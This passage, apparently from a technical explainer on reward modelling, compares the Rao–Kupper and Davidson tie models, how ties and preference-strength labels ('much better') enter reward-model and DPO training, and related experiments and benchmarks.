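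The odds differ because the models turn different proportions of each output's wins into ties. At a gap of 2, Davidson's model reduces both Bradley–Terry win probabilities by the same 17%, so the odds stay at $e^2$, or 7.4. The Rao–Kupper threshold removes 7% of the better output's wins but 36% of the worse output's. The worse output wins only when the error is large, and the threshold requires an even larger error, which removes a large share of those few wins.

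Agresti shows that a different ratio is simple in the Rao–Kupper model. If a tie counts as a failure to win, then at a gap of 2 the better output's odds of winning are 4.5 to 1 and the worse output's are 0.082 to 1. The ratio of these odds is $e^{2\Delta}$, or 55 here, for every threshold.

It's hard to tell from labels which model is right. Nobody observes the gap, so a fair test would compare the models' predictions for pairs with the same odds of winning. When the better output wins 10.8 times as often as the worse one, Rao–Kupper predicts ties on 11% of comparisons and Davidson on 15%. Rao and Kupper, and later Davidson, illustrated their models with an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon and expressed no preference in 43 of 300 comparisons. Agresti fitted two models to the secretaries' full seven-point answers. One extends Rao–Kupper, and the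 other reduces to Davidson's form, with a rescaled gap, when there are only three answers. Both fitted well, with almost equal misfit (49.8 and 48.2, where about 53 would be expected by chance), so a dataset of that size can't settle which model is right.

### What the shortcuts do to the reward gap

We can also use the two models to see how dropping or splitting ties affects a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the true gap is 2, raters follow one of the two models with the settings above, and there are plenty of labels.

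| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap if raters follow Rao–Kupper | Fitted gap if raters follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.38 | 2.00 |
| Count each as half a win | 1.91 | 1.48 |

Under Davidson's model, the comparisons that remain after dropping ties follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so dropping ties wastes information but doesn't bias the estimated gap. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) lists this among the model's attractions. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties makes the estimated gap too wide.

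Splitting ties makes the reward gap too small under both models. Under Davidson, gaps of 1, 2 and 4 shrink to 0.75, 1.48 and 2.82. This shrinkage is roughly proportional, so most of the effect is a change in the unit of reward.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, found the case in which the effect is only a change of unit. Elo ratings, which chess federations use, score a draw as half a win. This is equivalent to fitting Davidson's model with a tie weight of 2 and halving the gaps. The probabilities are then

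$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\Delta/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(\Delta/2)\,\sigma(-\Delta/2)$$

Half-win scoring corresponds to a rater who judges the pair twice, independently, and calls a tie if the two judgments differ. Equal outputs would then tie half the time, which is a strong assumption that is easy to make unintentionally. In English Premier League football, for example, only about a quarter of games end in a draw, which suggests a tie weight of about 0.7. No Rao–Kupper threshold produces the same probabilities as half-win scoring.

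Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply a similar argument to forced choice. They assume that raters follow Rao–Kupper and, when they would have called a tie, pick an output at random. On average, this has the same effect as splitting ties. With $\theta = e^\alpha$, the fitted gap is

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

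The added term always moves the gap towards zero, by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. This limit is 0.12 when the threshold is 0.5, and 0.51 when equal outputs tie half the time. The smallest gaps shrink by the largest percentage, 6% in the first case and 25% in the second.

But the bias depends on raters settling ties by coin flip. A rater who perceives a gap of 0.3 might call a tie if allowed to, but lean towards output 1 when forced to choose. If all raters follow such leanings, output 1 wins whenever the perceived gap is above zero, which has probability σ(Δ). The Bradley–Terry model is then exactly right, and there is no bias to correct. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose solving the formula for the true gap during training and subtracting the bias. This could overcorrect if raters have leanings, and it requires a guess at the threshold, because forced-choice labels don't record ties.

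### Does one tie parameter fit everything?

Edwards objects that Davidson's model can infer different relative strengths from records with the same points. Suppose one pair of chess players has 48 wins, 24 losses and no draws, and another pair has 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 draws. Counting draws as half a win, both records come to 48 points against 24. Fitted to each pair separately, Davidson's model estimates that the stronger player is twice as strong as the other in the first pair and four times as strong in the second, because the draws in each fit affect only the tie weight. Edwards therefore recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating the tie weight.

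For a reward model, the problem mostly disappears when all pairs share one tie weight. Firth and colleagues note that the best-fitting strengths depend on each item's wins plus half its ties. If we fix the tie weight at 0.649, for example because thousands of other pairs support it, both records give a gap of 0.92. Extra ties between two outputs then pull their rewards together.

Using one tie parameter for every pair can make a model fit ties poorly. Ameli and colleagues fitted both classical models to Chatbot Arena votes and found errors of more than 10% in the tie outcomes. When they let the tie parameter vary by pair, as the sum of a contribution from each chatbot, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. Chatbot Arena has many votes for each pair of chatbots, enough to estimate the extra parameters. A reward model usually has only one or a few labels for each pair of outputs, so it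 would have to predict the tie parameter from the prompt or the rater.

Each rater may well need their own noise and threshold parameters, because the two affect ties differently. Suppose two raters share a threshold of 0.5 in units of reward, but one has β = 1 and the other, who is more precise, has β = 2. When the two options have equal reward, the more precise rater calls a tie on 46% of pairs and the other on 24%. When the rewards differ by 2, the more precise rater calls a tie on only 4% of pairs and the other on 11%. A rater who calls many ties may therefore be careful, and a developer should check which pairs the rater ties before lowering that rater's weight.

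### Training on tied pairs

The loss for each label is again the negative logarithm of its probability. Under Rao–Kupper, the loss for a win by output 1 is $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$, the Bradley–Terry loss shifted by the threshold. The tie probability can be rewritten as a product of the two win probabilities and a constant, so the loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}^{\text{RK}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha) - \log\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha) - \log(e^{2\alpha}-1)$$

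Apart from the last term, this is the loss for a win by output 1 plus the loss for a win by output 2. The last term is constant if the developer fixes the threshold α, so it doesn't affect training. If the model learns α, the term is needed, because otherwise training could reduce the loss on every pair by lowering α.

Davidson's model has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}^{\text{D}} = \log\!\big(e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu\big) - \log\nu$$

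which is the average of its two win losses, again with an added constant. Differentiating these losses shows how hard a tied pair pulls the gap back towards zero:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}^{\text{RK}}}{d\Delta} = P(1\succ2) - P(2\succ1), \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}^{\text{D}}}{d\Delta} = \tfrac12\big[P(1\succ2) - P(2\succ1)\big]$$

Each formula uses its own model's probabilities. For a target of 0.5, the pull is $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$. The table compares the formulas at the same settings as before.

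| Gap the model has learned | Pull, Rao–Kupper | Pull, Davidson | Pull, target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

A tie pulls the two outputs' scores together more than twice as strongly under Rao–Kupper as under Davidson, because Rao–Kupper assigns a much lower probability to a tie between outputs with very different scores. The stronger pull helps if the reward model has learned a false difference, but it does more damage if an annotator carelessly marks a tie when one output is clearly better. A lapse rate would limit that damage, as it does for ordinary choices.

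The same losses work for DPO. As Chen and colleagues note, DPO's formula for the reward comes from the penalised objective and doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. One can therefore replace Δ in either tie loss with the policy's implied reward gap $d$, which is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ in place of the winner and the loser. (*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) makes the same substitution for models with more thresholds.) By the chain rule, the gradient for a tied pair under Rao–Kupper is

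$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tau\,\big[P(1\succ2)-P(2\succ1)\big]\,\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)}$$

and Davidson's model adds a factor of one half. If output 1 has gained probability relative to output 2 since training began, a gradient step reverses some of that gain.

The tie loss is lowest when the gap $d$ is zero, which happens when the policy has the same odds between the two outputs as the reference model. If the reference model is three times as likely to produce output 1 as output 2, perhaps because output 1 is shorter, the tie loss favours keeping that ratio over making the outputs equally likely. Tied pairs have no gradient at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. They affect training only after the other pairs have moved the policy, and then they act like an extra penalty for drifting from the reference model.

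Chen and colleagues set the threshold to log 3, about 1.1, and the tie weight to 2 (they write this as 2ν with ν = 1). Both values assume that equal outputs tie half the time. A developer who expects equal outputs to tie at a rate of $t$ can instead set the threshold to $\log\frac{1+t}{1-t}$ or the tie weight to $\frac{2t}{1-t}$, or learn the parameter along with the rewards.

### What does the rater mean by a tie?

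All these losses treat a tie as evidence that the two rewards are close. This is correct when the rater means the outputs are equally good. For example, two recipes that differ only in the order of the ingredients should have nearly the same reward.

A rater may also call a tie because **both outputs are bad**, as when two answers each give the wrong dose of a medicine. The gap is again close to zero, so the models represent the comparison correctly. But they depend only on the gap, so they lose the information that neither answer is acceptable. Recording this requires a label for each output, like the yes-or-no labels that Fang and colleagues add. The wording of the question can also affect whether a judge labels such a pair a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu had language models label ties by asking whether two responses were "equally good", and a judge could reasonably answer no if both were equally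 bad. In their evaluations, they offered "Neither" and "Both" as separate answers but excluded these answers from the win rates.

Sometimes the rater **cannot tell** which output is better. Rao and Kupper had this case in mind, and *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* likewise introduces ties as pairs on which a judge cannot express a real preference. The threshold model represents these ties well when the difference really is small, but poorly when the difference is large and hidden from the rater. If one of two computer programs has a security hole that only an expert would notice, a layperson's tie pulls the programs' rewards together just as a careful expert's tie would. A wider threshold for that rater on that kind of prompt would weaken the pull, but the tie label alone doesn't show that the rater needs one. An interface with separate buttons for "equal" and "not sure" would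 let the developer drop the "not sure" answers.

The hardest case is a pair that the rater thinks **cannot be compared**. For example, a rater might call a tie between a blunt, accurate reply to a grieving user and a kind but vague one because neither seems better overall. If a misspelt word in the blunt reply were corrected, nearly everyone would prefer the corrected version to the original, but the rater would probably still decline to rank it against the kind reply.

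No single scale fits these three judgments. If the blunt and kind replies have equal rewards, and the corrected reply beats the original 99% of the time, the corrected reply must have a much higher reward than both. With the settings used above, Rao–Kupper and Davidson then predict a tie between the corrected reply and the kind one at most 1% of the time. Changing the threshold or the tie weight can raise that figure, but it also raises the predicted tie rate for every other pair with the same reward gap.

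Separate scores for separate qualities would represent such a pair better. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) ask a language model to compare two texts and name the features on which they differ. Their statistical model gives each text a score for each feature. If the language model doesn't mention a feature, the statistical model treats the omission as evidence that the two scores are close, and the probability of an omission has the same form as Davidson's tie probability. With separate scores, the blunt reply could win on accuracy and lose on kindness. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality should count before training a policy on a single reward.

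## Should raters be allowed to call a tie?

Tie models need tie labels, but many developers choose not to collect them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference* why they left out a tie option. In their dataset, built at the chip company NVIDIA, raters had to say that one output was slightly better, better or much better than the other. Raters could decline to choose only when both outputs were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

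Wang and colleagues wanted raters to commit to a choice and to look for differences, even minor ones. This is reasonable, because a rater paid a fixed amount per pair can click "equal" without reading anything and will rarely look badly wrong.

### Forced choice and close pairs

The raters also scored each output's helpfulness on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of pairs with equal scores, raters still consistently preferred one output. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can reveal differences too small to show up in the scores. This is the best argument for making raters choose.

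But some of that consistency may be luck, because each pair went to three to five raters and the researchers kept only the three most similar labels. If every rater were indifferent and called one side slightly better at random, three raters would all agree 25% of the time. With four raters, the three most similar labels would match 62.5% of the time. With five, they would always match, because at least three raters must have chosen the same side.

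Forced choice didn't get rid of ties either, because they reappeared as disagreements between raters. Wang and colleagues averaged the three labels for each pair, and for 22% of pairs the average rounded to zero. They discarded these pairs as too uncertain to train on. They also removed pairs whose three labels were far apart, so a zero typically meant that two raters slightly preferred one output and the third slightly preferred the other. A developer with only one rater per pair would not see these disagreements and would train on each answer as a definite preference.

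Discarding the split pairs also has a drawback, because many of them probably did have a better output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three raters split two to one on 75% of pairs when the reward gap is 0, and still on 59% when the gap is 1.

When raters have to choose, their habits may also influence more of their choices. Raters called the second output slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, while the stronger labels were more evenly balanced (23.1% and 21.7%). Wang and colleagues suggest that raters may favour whichever output they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second outputs. The helpfulness scores show a similar tilt towards the second output, so the difference in models could explain most of the gap.

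### The "About Equal" experiments

The case for allowing ties comes partly from robotics. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate. The robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. Nobody can see the difference, so a forced answer is close to random.

The researchers tested an "About Equal" button on four simulated tasks: controlling an abstract system with six variables, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. The reward was a weighted sum of features, such as the car's speed and its distance from another car. For each task, they created 100 simulated users with random weights. A program asked each user to compare pairs of behaviours and estimated the user's weights from the answers. The researchers then measured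 how closely the estimates matched the true weights.

With the button, the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, and the program learned the weights faster. But the fall in wrong answers was built into the simulation. The users followed the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 1, so they called a tie whenever the gap they perceived was smaller than that. For a true gap of 0.5, the model gives these answers:

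| | Right | Wrong | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 62% | 38% | – |
| With "About Equal" | 38% | 18% | 44% |

The tie button removes many right answers along with the wrong ones, so faster learning could come from either the lower error rate or the information in the ties about how close the two options are.

To separate these explanations, Bıyık and colleagues gave another 100 simulated users the tie button on each task, but in one condition the program ignored every tie and moved on to a new question. Users made errors by the same rule in both conditions, so any difference had to come from the information in the ties. Using the ties improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks and made very little difference in the abstract one.

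The program also learned faster with ties than with forced choice when it was not given each user's threshold for calling a tie, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 2. It learned more slowly than when it was given the threshold.

The researchers also recruited real people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm, but did not give them the button. They answered 30 forced-choice questions per task. Half came from an older method that picks questions whose answers the program can't predict, and half from a new method that also favours questions the user can answer confidently. People found the new method's questions easier (p < 0.005) and, in the driving and tossing tasks, reported significantly fewer pairs that they could not tell apart.

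The evidence from real users supports asking better questions, which reduces the need for ties, but it doesn't show how people would use a tie button. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer paper that includes the same experiments, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) suggest that future interfaces could also let people say they like or dislike both options.

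### How much does a tie tell us?

The value of a tie option depends on what raters do when the outputs are close. The table below shows how much Fisher information one comparison gives about the reward gap. The higher the number, the fewer labels are needed for the same precision. In both tie columns, raters call equal outputs a tie 46% of the time, as the simulated robot users do.

| True gap | Forced choice | Tie option, Rao–Kupper rater | Tie option, Davidson rater |
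|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the Rao–Kupper model, a rater calls a tie only when they perceive a small gap between the outputs. Allowing ties therefore records the rater's perception in finer detail and gives more information at every gap in the table. In the Davidson model, ties take the same proportion of votes from both outputs. On close pairs, this mostly leaves fewer votes to show which output is better. Allowing ties helps only when the gap is large, because ties are then much more common than votes for the worse output, and their frequency shows how far apart the outputs are.

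Bıyık and colleagues simulated Rao–Kupper raters, a choice that favoured the tie option. Ignoring the ties hurt because, under the same model, discarding them at a gap of 2 cuts the information from 0.20 to 0.07, which is less than forced choice provides. A developer who offers a tie button and then discards the ties may therefore be worse off than one who never offered it.

### Training language models on ties

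Chen and colleagues tested the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO on translation and summarisation, using ties that no person had labelled. For translation, a language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them against a reference translation. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English.

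The summarisation data had human preferences but no ties. Chen and colleagues first trained a model on all the pairs with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie. This produced about 14,000 ties, 15% of the data.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. Models trained with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. The researchers repeated the training with different penalty weights, and the tie-aware versions did better at a given distance from the reference model. This makes it unlikely that the ties simply acted like a larger penalty.

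The clearest benefit was in the sizes of the reward gaps. The next table shows results on new Chinese–English pairs for models trained with a penalty weight of 0.1. Accuracy is how often the Rao–Kupper formula, applied to the model's reward gap, correctly labels a pair as a tie or as a win for the right output.

| Training | Accuracy, clear pairs | Accuracy, tied pairs | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps, tied pairs |
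|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 | 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs often gave very different scores to translations that the metric rated almost the same. Its score gaps on these tied pairs averaged close to zero, but their standard deviation was 13.2, larger than the average gap on clear pairs. The Rao–Kupper loss largely fixed this, although the model also became less accurate on clear pairs.

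The comparison with ordinary DPO is a little unfair, because ordinary DPO was given the slightly higher-scoring output in each tied pair as a definite winner. A target of 0.5 for those pairs would have been a better baseline, since it also pulls the gap towards zero and needs no tie model. Ties also made up half of the translation data, probably far more than human raters would produce.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models as raters, Llama 3 and Qwen2, which are open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters each. They asked both models whether the two outputs in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Because so few ties would hardly affect training, the researchers built smaller datasets with different proportions of tied pairs. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on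 each dataset, once with ordinary DPO and once with the Rao–Kupper version. One of the two large models labelled the ties and the other judged the results.

The Rao–Kupper version's win rate against ordinary DPO rose with the proportion of ties, and was well above 50% when all the data were ties. When Llama labelled and Qwen judged, the win rate was above 50% whenever ties made up more than 20% of the data. The results were slightly weaker when Qwen labelled and Llama judged, perhaps because Qwen called ties too readily.

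The result for data made up entirely of ties is less impressive than it looks. Tied pairs have no gradient until other pairs have moved the policy, so a model trained only on ties should remain essentially the same as the reference model. Ordinary DPO learned from the original forced choices on those pairs. The win rate therefore suggests that not training at all is better than training on forced choices between equally good outputs. This is useful to know, but a developer could act on it by dropping the ties.

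Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried to correct for ties that forced-choice labels might hide. With a threshold of log 5, a small model's accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of comparisons judged by Llama and 53.7% of those judged by Qwen. However, the correction makes small gaps count for about 1.8 times as much in the loss, which is similar to changing β. Without a comparison against other values of β, we can't attribute the gain to hidden ties.

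None of these experiments shows that human tie labels improve a reward model or a chatbot. The ties came from a translation metric, a DPO model's own gaps or language models, and Liu, Ge and Zhu call the lack of human-labelled ties their main limitation. The experiments do give a good reason not to train on near-ties as if they had clear winners. Whether the developer should model near-ties or drop them is still open. Huang and colleagues' results on MultiPref don't settle this, because part of the gain may have come from removing doubtful pairs.

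An interface could avoid the dilemma by letting raters call a tie and then asking those who did which output they would pick if they had to. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe this procedure when they set up their theory, but they assume that the second answer is a coin flip. Collecting that answer from real raters would test the assumption. It would also record the small differences that Wang and colleagues want raters to look for, though it would require one extra click on each tied pair.

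### When people call ties

Chatbot Arena offers a tie button, so its votes show how people use one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) looked at pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and one pair in ten had a rate above 22.9%. Among closely matched pairs, where neither chatbot won more than 60% of the decisive votes, the median was 21.1%. Across all these pairs, the tie rate tended to fall as the winner's margin grew (correlation −0.58).

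Both tie models predict this, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that people mostly use the button to avoid effort, because lazy voters would call ties about equally often for every pair. But Chatbot Arena's voters are volunteers comparing answers to their own questions, so they have less reason to rush than paid raters. The tie rates for each pair of chatbots are also averages over many prompts, and two chatbots can be evenly matched overall even if one or the other gives a much better answer to almost every prompt.

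Lee also estimates how ties affect the number of votes needed to tell which of two chatbots people prefer. For a close pair, at the tenth percentile of margins, the estimate is 186 votes when ties are dropped and 300 when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect.

That conclusion seems wrong, because the calculation assumes half-votes are as noisy as full votes. Counting ties as halves moves the average closer to 50%, but it also reduces the variance. If ties are dropped, collecting 186 decisive votes at a tie rate of 21% takes about 236 comparisons. Counting ties as halves also takes about 236 when the variance is calculated correctly, so the two treatments are equally good for deciding which of two close competitors is better.

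### Do tie models give better rankings?

In a larger set of 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, 20.4% were ties. When Ameli and colleagues let the tie parameter vary between chatbots, the typical error in the number of ties for a pair of chatbots fell from 104 to 17 under Rao–Kupper and from 110 to 17 under Davidson. This is roughly a sixfold improvement, far short of the two orders of magnitude they report. The more flexible model also used 2,709 parameters instead of 130, and it was hardly any better at predicting a single vote, since the average loss per vote under Rao–Kupper fell only from 1.0095 to 1.0050.

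The votes also help to choose between the two classical models. With a single tie parameter, the loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao–Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson. Over 1.37 million votes, that is a difference of almost 700 units of log-likelihood, which is overwhelming evidence for Rao–Kupper if the votes are independent. When the tie parameter varied, so that some chatbots could tie more often than others, the losses were almost equal, at 1.0050 and 1.0052. Varying the tie parameter therefore reduced the loss much more than switching formulas did.

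Ameli and colleagues compared models with and without ties, and the leading chatbots ranked about the same in all of them. Lower down, the rankings depended more on whether the model allowed chatbots' performances to be correlated than on how it handled ties.

With little data, a simple rule may be enough. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, ranks machine-learning algorithms by how often one beats another across datasets. Instead of using Davidson's model, Wainer gives each side half of the ties, rounded up. In one example, an algorithm beats another on 17 datasets, loses on none and ties on three. Dropping the ties would make the most likely gap in strength infinite. The rule gives 19 wins to 2 and a gap of 2.25, although rounding up also turns 20 datasets into 21 results.

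### Testing reward models on ties

Most benchmarks for reward models leave out pairs without a clear winner, so they can't detect when a model gives equally good outputs very different scores. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests for this by requiring the spread among correct answers' scores to be smaller than the gap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, and two reward models score four answers.

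| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Green | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Violet | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Brown (incorrect) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models put all the correct answers above brown, so an ordinary accuracy test would treat them as equally good. But Model A's scores for the correct answers span 4 points, and the lowest is only 1 point above brown, so it fails the Ties test. Model B passes, with a spread of 0.3 and a gap of 1.9. Training on Model A's scores with a penalty weight of 1 would multiply the probability of red relative to violet by 55, while training on Model B's would multiply it by only 1.3.

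The test compares the gaps between a model's scores only with each other, so multiplying all the scores by the same number doesn't change the result. It therefore works without knowing β or the true rewards. The benchmark's creators decided which answers count as equally good, and they used questions where this is obvious, so a reward model could pass and still give very different scores to two essays that human raters would call a tie.

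## How do labels such as "much better" enter training?

A rater who calls one output "much better" reports how strong the preference is as well as which output won, but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner. According to Lambert, most developers keep only the winner too. Those who use preference strength have mostly modified the Bradley–Terry loss by subtracting a margin from the reward gap, multiplying the loss by a weight, or replacing the definite winner with a probability. The ordered-logit model instead starts from an assumption about how raters choose their labels.

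Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe. Output 1 is complete and output 2 leaves out the yeast. The rater calls output 1 "much better". Wang and colleagues code this label as a strength of 3, "better" as 2 and "slightly better" as 1. The reward model currently scores output 1 higher than output 2 by 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is then 0.31, and the pull (the slope of the loss) is 0.27. Both numbers would be the same if the rater had said "slightly better".

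### Margin loss

Meta's developers wanted the reward model for their Llama 2 chatbot to separate two outputs further when raters saw a bigger difference. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, they subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$$

The raters chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". The developers tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for these labels, and also smaller margins of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0.

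With a margin of 3, the recipe pair has the same loss as an ordinary pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2. The loss is 2.13 and the pull is σ(2), or 0.88. With a margin of 1, the loss would be 0.69 and the pull 0.50. With the margin of 3, the pull continues to widen the gap even after the gap reaches the margin. It is 0.50 at a gap of 3 and 0.12 at a gap of 5, and it never reaches zero.

The absolute size of the margins matters because they are in the same unit as the raters' errors. Larger margins pushed Llama 2's reward scores further towards the extremes. (Meta dropped the margin for the next generation, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives diminishing improvements as the reason.)

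Margins can also come from sources other than a graded label. If raters score each output from 1 to 5, Lambert suggests using the difference in scores, so a 5 against a 2 gives a margin of 3. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sets each margin from an estimate of preference strength, and also combines margins with soft labels. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, bring the margin into DPO:

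$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d - m), \qquad m = \alpha f(s_w - s_l)$$

Here $d$ is the policy's implied reward gap, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the winner and the loser, $f$ is an increasing function, and α sets the size of the margins. With α = 0, this is ordinary DPO. A developer has to choose α together with the penalty weight τ. For example, with τ = 0.1, a gap of 3 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one by $e^{30}$. Even this large a change requires raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) by only about 10% if the chosen output has 300 tokens.

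### Why the margin loss is not a model of labels

Amini and colleagues interpret the margin loss probabilistically. If the rater perceives each reward with a Gumbel error, as in the Bradley–Terry model, then σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the perceived gap is larger than $m$. Minimising the loss therefore maximises the probability that every pair's perceived gap exceeds its margin.

But this is not the probability that the rater chooses a particular label. A perceived gap of 4 exceeds the margins for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", but the rater can choose only one. At a true gap of 5, the formula gives these labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.88, which add up to 2.8. At a gap of 0, the probabilities of all six labels, three for each output, add up to only 0.87.

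Taking the strength as given and modelling only the winner doesn't help either. With a margin of 3 and two equal outputs, the formula gives each output a 5% chance of winning and leaves 90% unassigned. If we treat that 90% as the probability of a tie, we get the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold of 3, which models ties rather than strong preferences.

The margin loss is still defensible. Amini and colleagues relate it to softmax margin, an older training method that penalises serious mistakes more heavily. A developer may want that heavier penalty whatever process produced the labels. But this reasoning doesn't determine whether the margin for "much better" should be 1 or 3.

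### Scaled loss

Wang and colleagues put the strength in front of the loss instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

For the recipe pair, the loss is 0.94 and the pull is 0.81, both three times their Bradley–Terry values. As the gap grows, the pull falls faster than it does under the margin loss, to 0.14 at a gap of 3, but it never reaches zero.

Multiplying the recipe pair's loss by three gives the same total loss as including the pair three times with an ordinary binary label. The scaled loss is the negative logarithm of $\sigma(\Delta)^3$, the probability that three independent votes all go to output 1. The method therefore assumes that one "much better" label counts as much evidence as three "slightly better" labels. Like the margin loss, it does not give the probability of each label.

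Giving a label more weight adds evidence for the winner without specifying a larger gap. Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best-fitting gap unchanged, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the same best fit as ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The relative weights affect the best fit only when labels of different strengths conflict. In practice, training stops before the best fit, so pairs with larger weights will usually also end up with larger gaps.

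Wang and colleagues argue that a loss of 2.13 is too high for a pair the model already ranks correctly, so the margin could drive the model away from correct predictions. This seems wrong for the pair itself, because training follows the slope of the loss. On the recipe pair, the two methods have similar slopes (0.88 and 0.81), and both widen the gap in the right direction. Any harm would have to come through other pairs that depend on the same parameters.

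The methods differ more when the gap is far from 1. If the model wrongly prefers the recipe without yeast by 3, the pull is 1.00 with the margin and 2.86 with scaling. Scaling therefore concentrates training more on serious mistakes, and less on pairs that are already well separated, than the margin does. Wang and colleagues also expect scaling to be more robust to labelling errors, because raters make more errors on slight preferences, which get the smallest weights. That is plausible, but when a rater clicks on the wrong end of the scale, the pull in the wrong direction is three times as large as under plain Bradley–Terry.

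The names of these losses can be confusing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that is a scaled loss, because the number representing preference strength multiplies the logarithm. This number is 1 for two outputs of the same quality level, 3 for neighbouring levels, and 10 for a good output against a bad one.

### Soft labels

Apple's developers had the same four levels of preference as Meta's, but they gave each level a target probability $p$, as *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* explains. The loss is

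$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss when $p = 1$ and the loss some developers use for ties when $p = 0.5$. *Beyond Binary Preferences* gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example targets for the four levels.

The pull is $p - \sigma(\Delta)$. With a target of 0.95, the recipe pair has a loss of 0.36 and a pull of 0.22, slightly less than under Bradley–Terry. A soft label never pushes the gap up harder than an ordinary label, so it conveys preference strength by reducing the upward push from weak preferences.

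The pull reaches zero when σ(Δ) equals $p$, at a gap of

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a target of 0.95, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94, and training on the label reduces any larger gap towards that value. The other three targets have their lowest loss at gaps of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62, so choosing the probabilities sets a target gap for each label. The highest target also limits how strong a preference the labels can express. If raters called the alternative "much better" than a recipe without yeast and "much better" than one with a poisonous ingredient, both comparisons would get a target gap of 2.94.

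*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels as estimates of the true preference probability, for example the share of several raters who chose output 1. If four of five raters chose it, 0.8 is a natural target. Using a single rater's "much better" as a soft label means assuming that it also indicates a choice probability, but which probability is less obvious.

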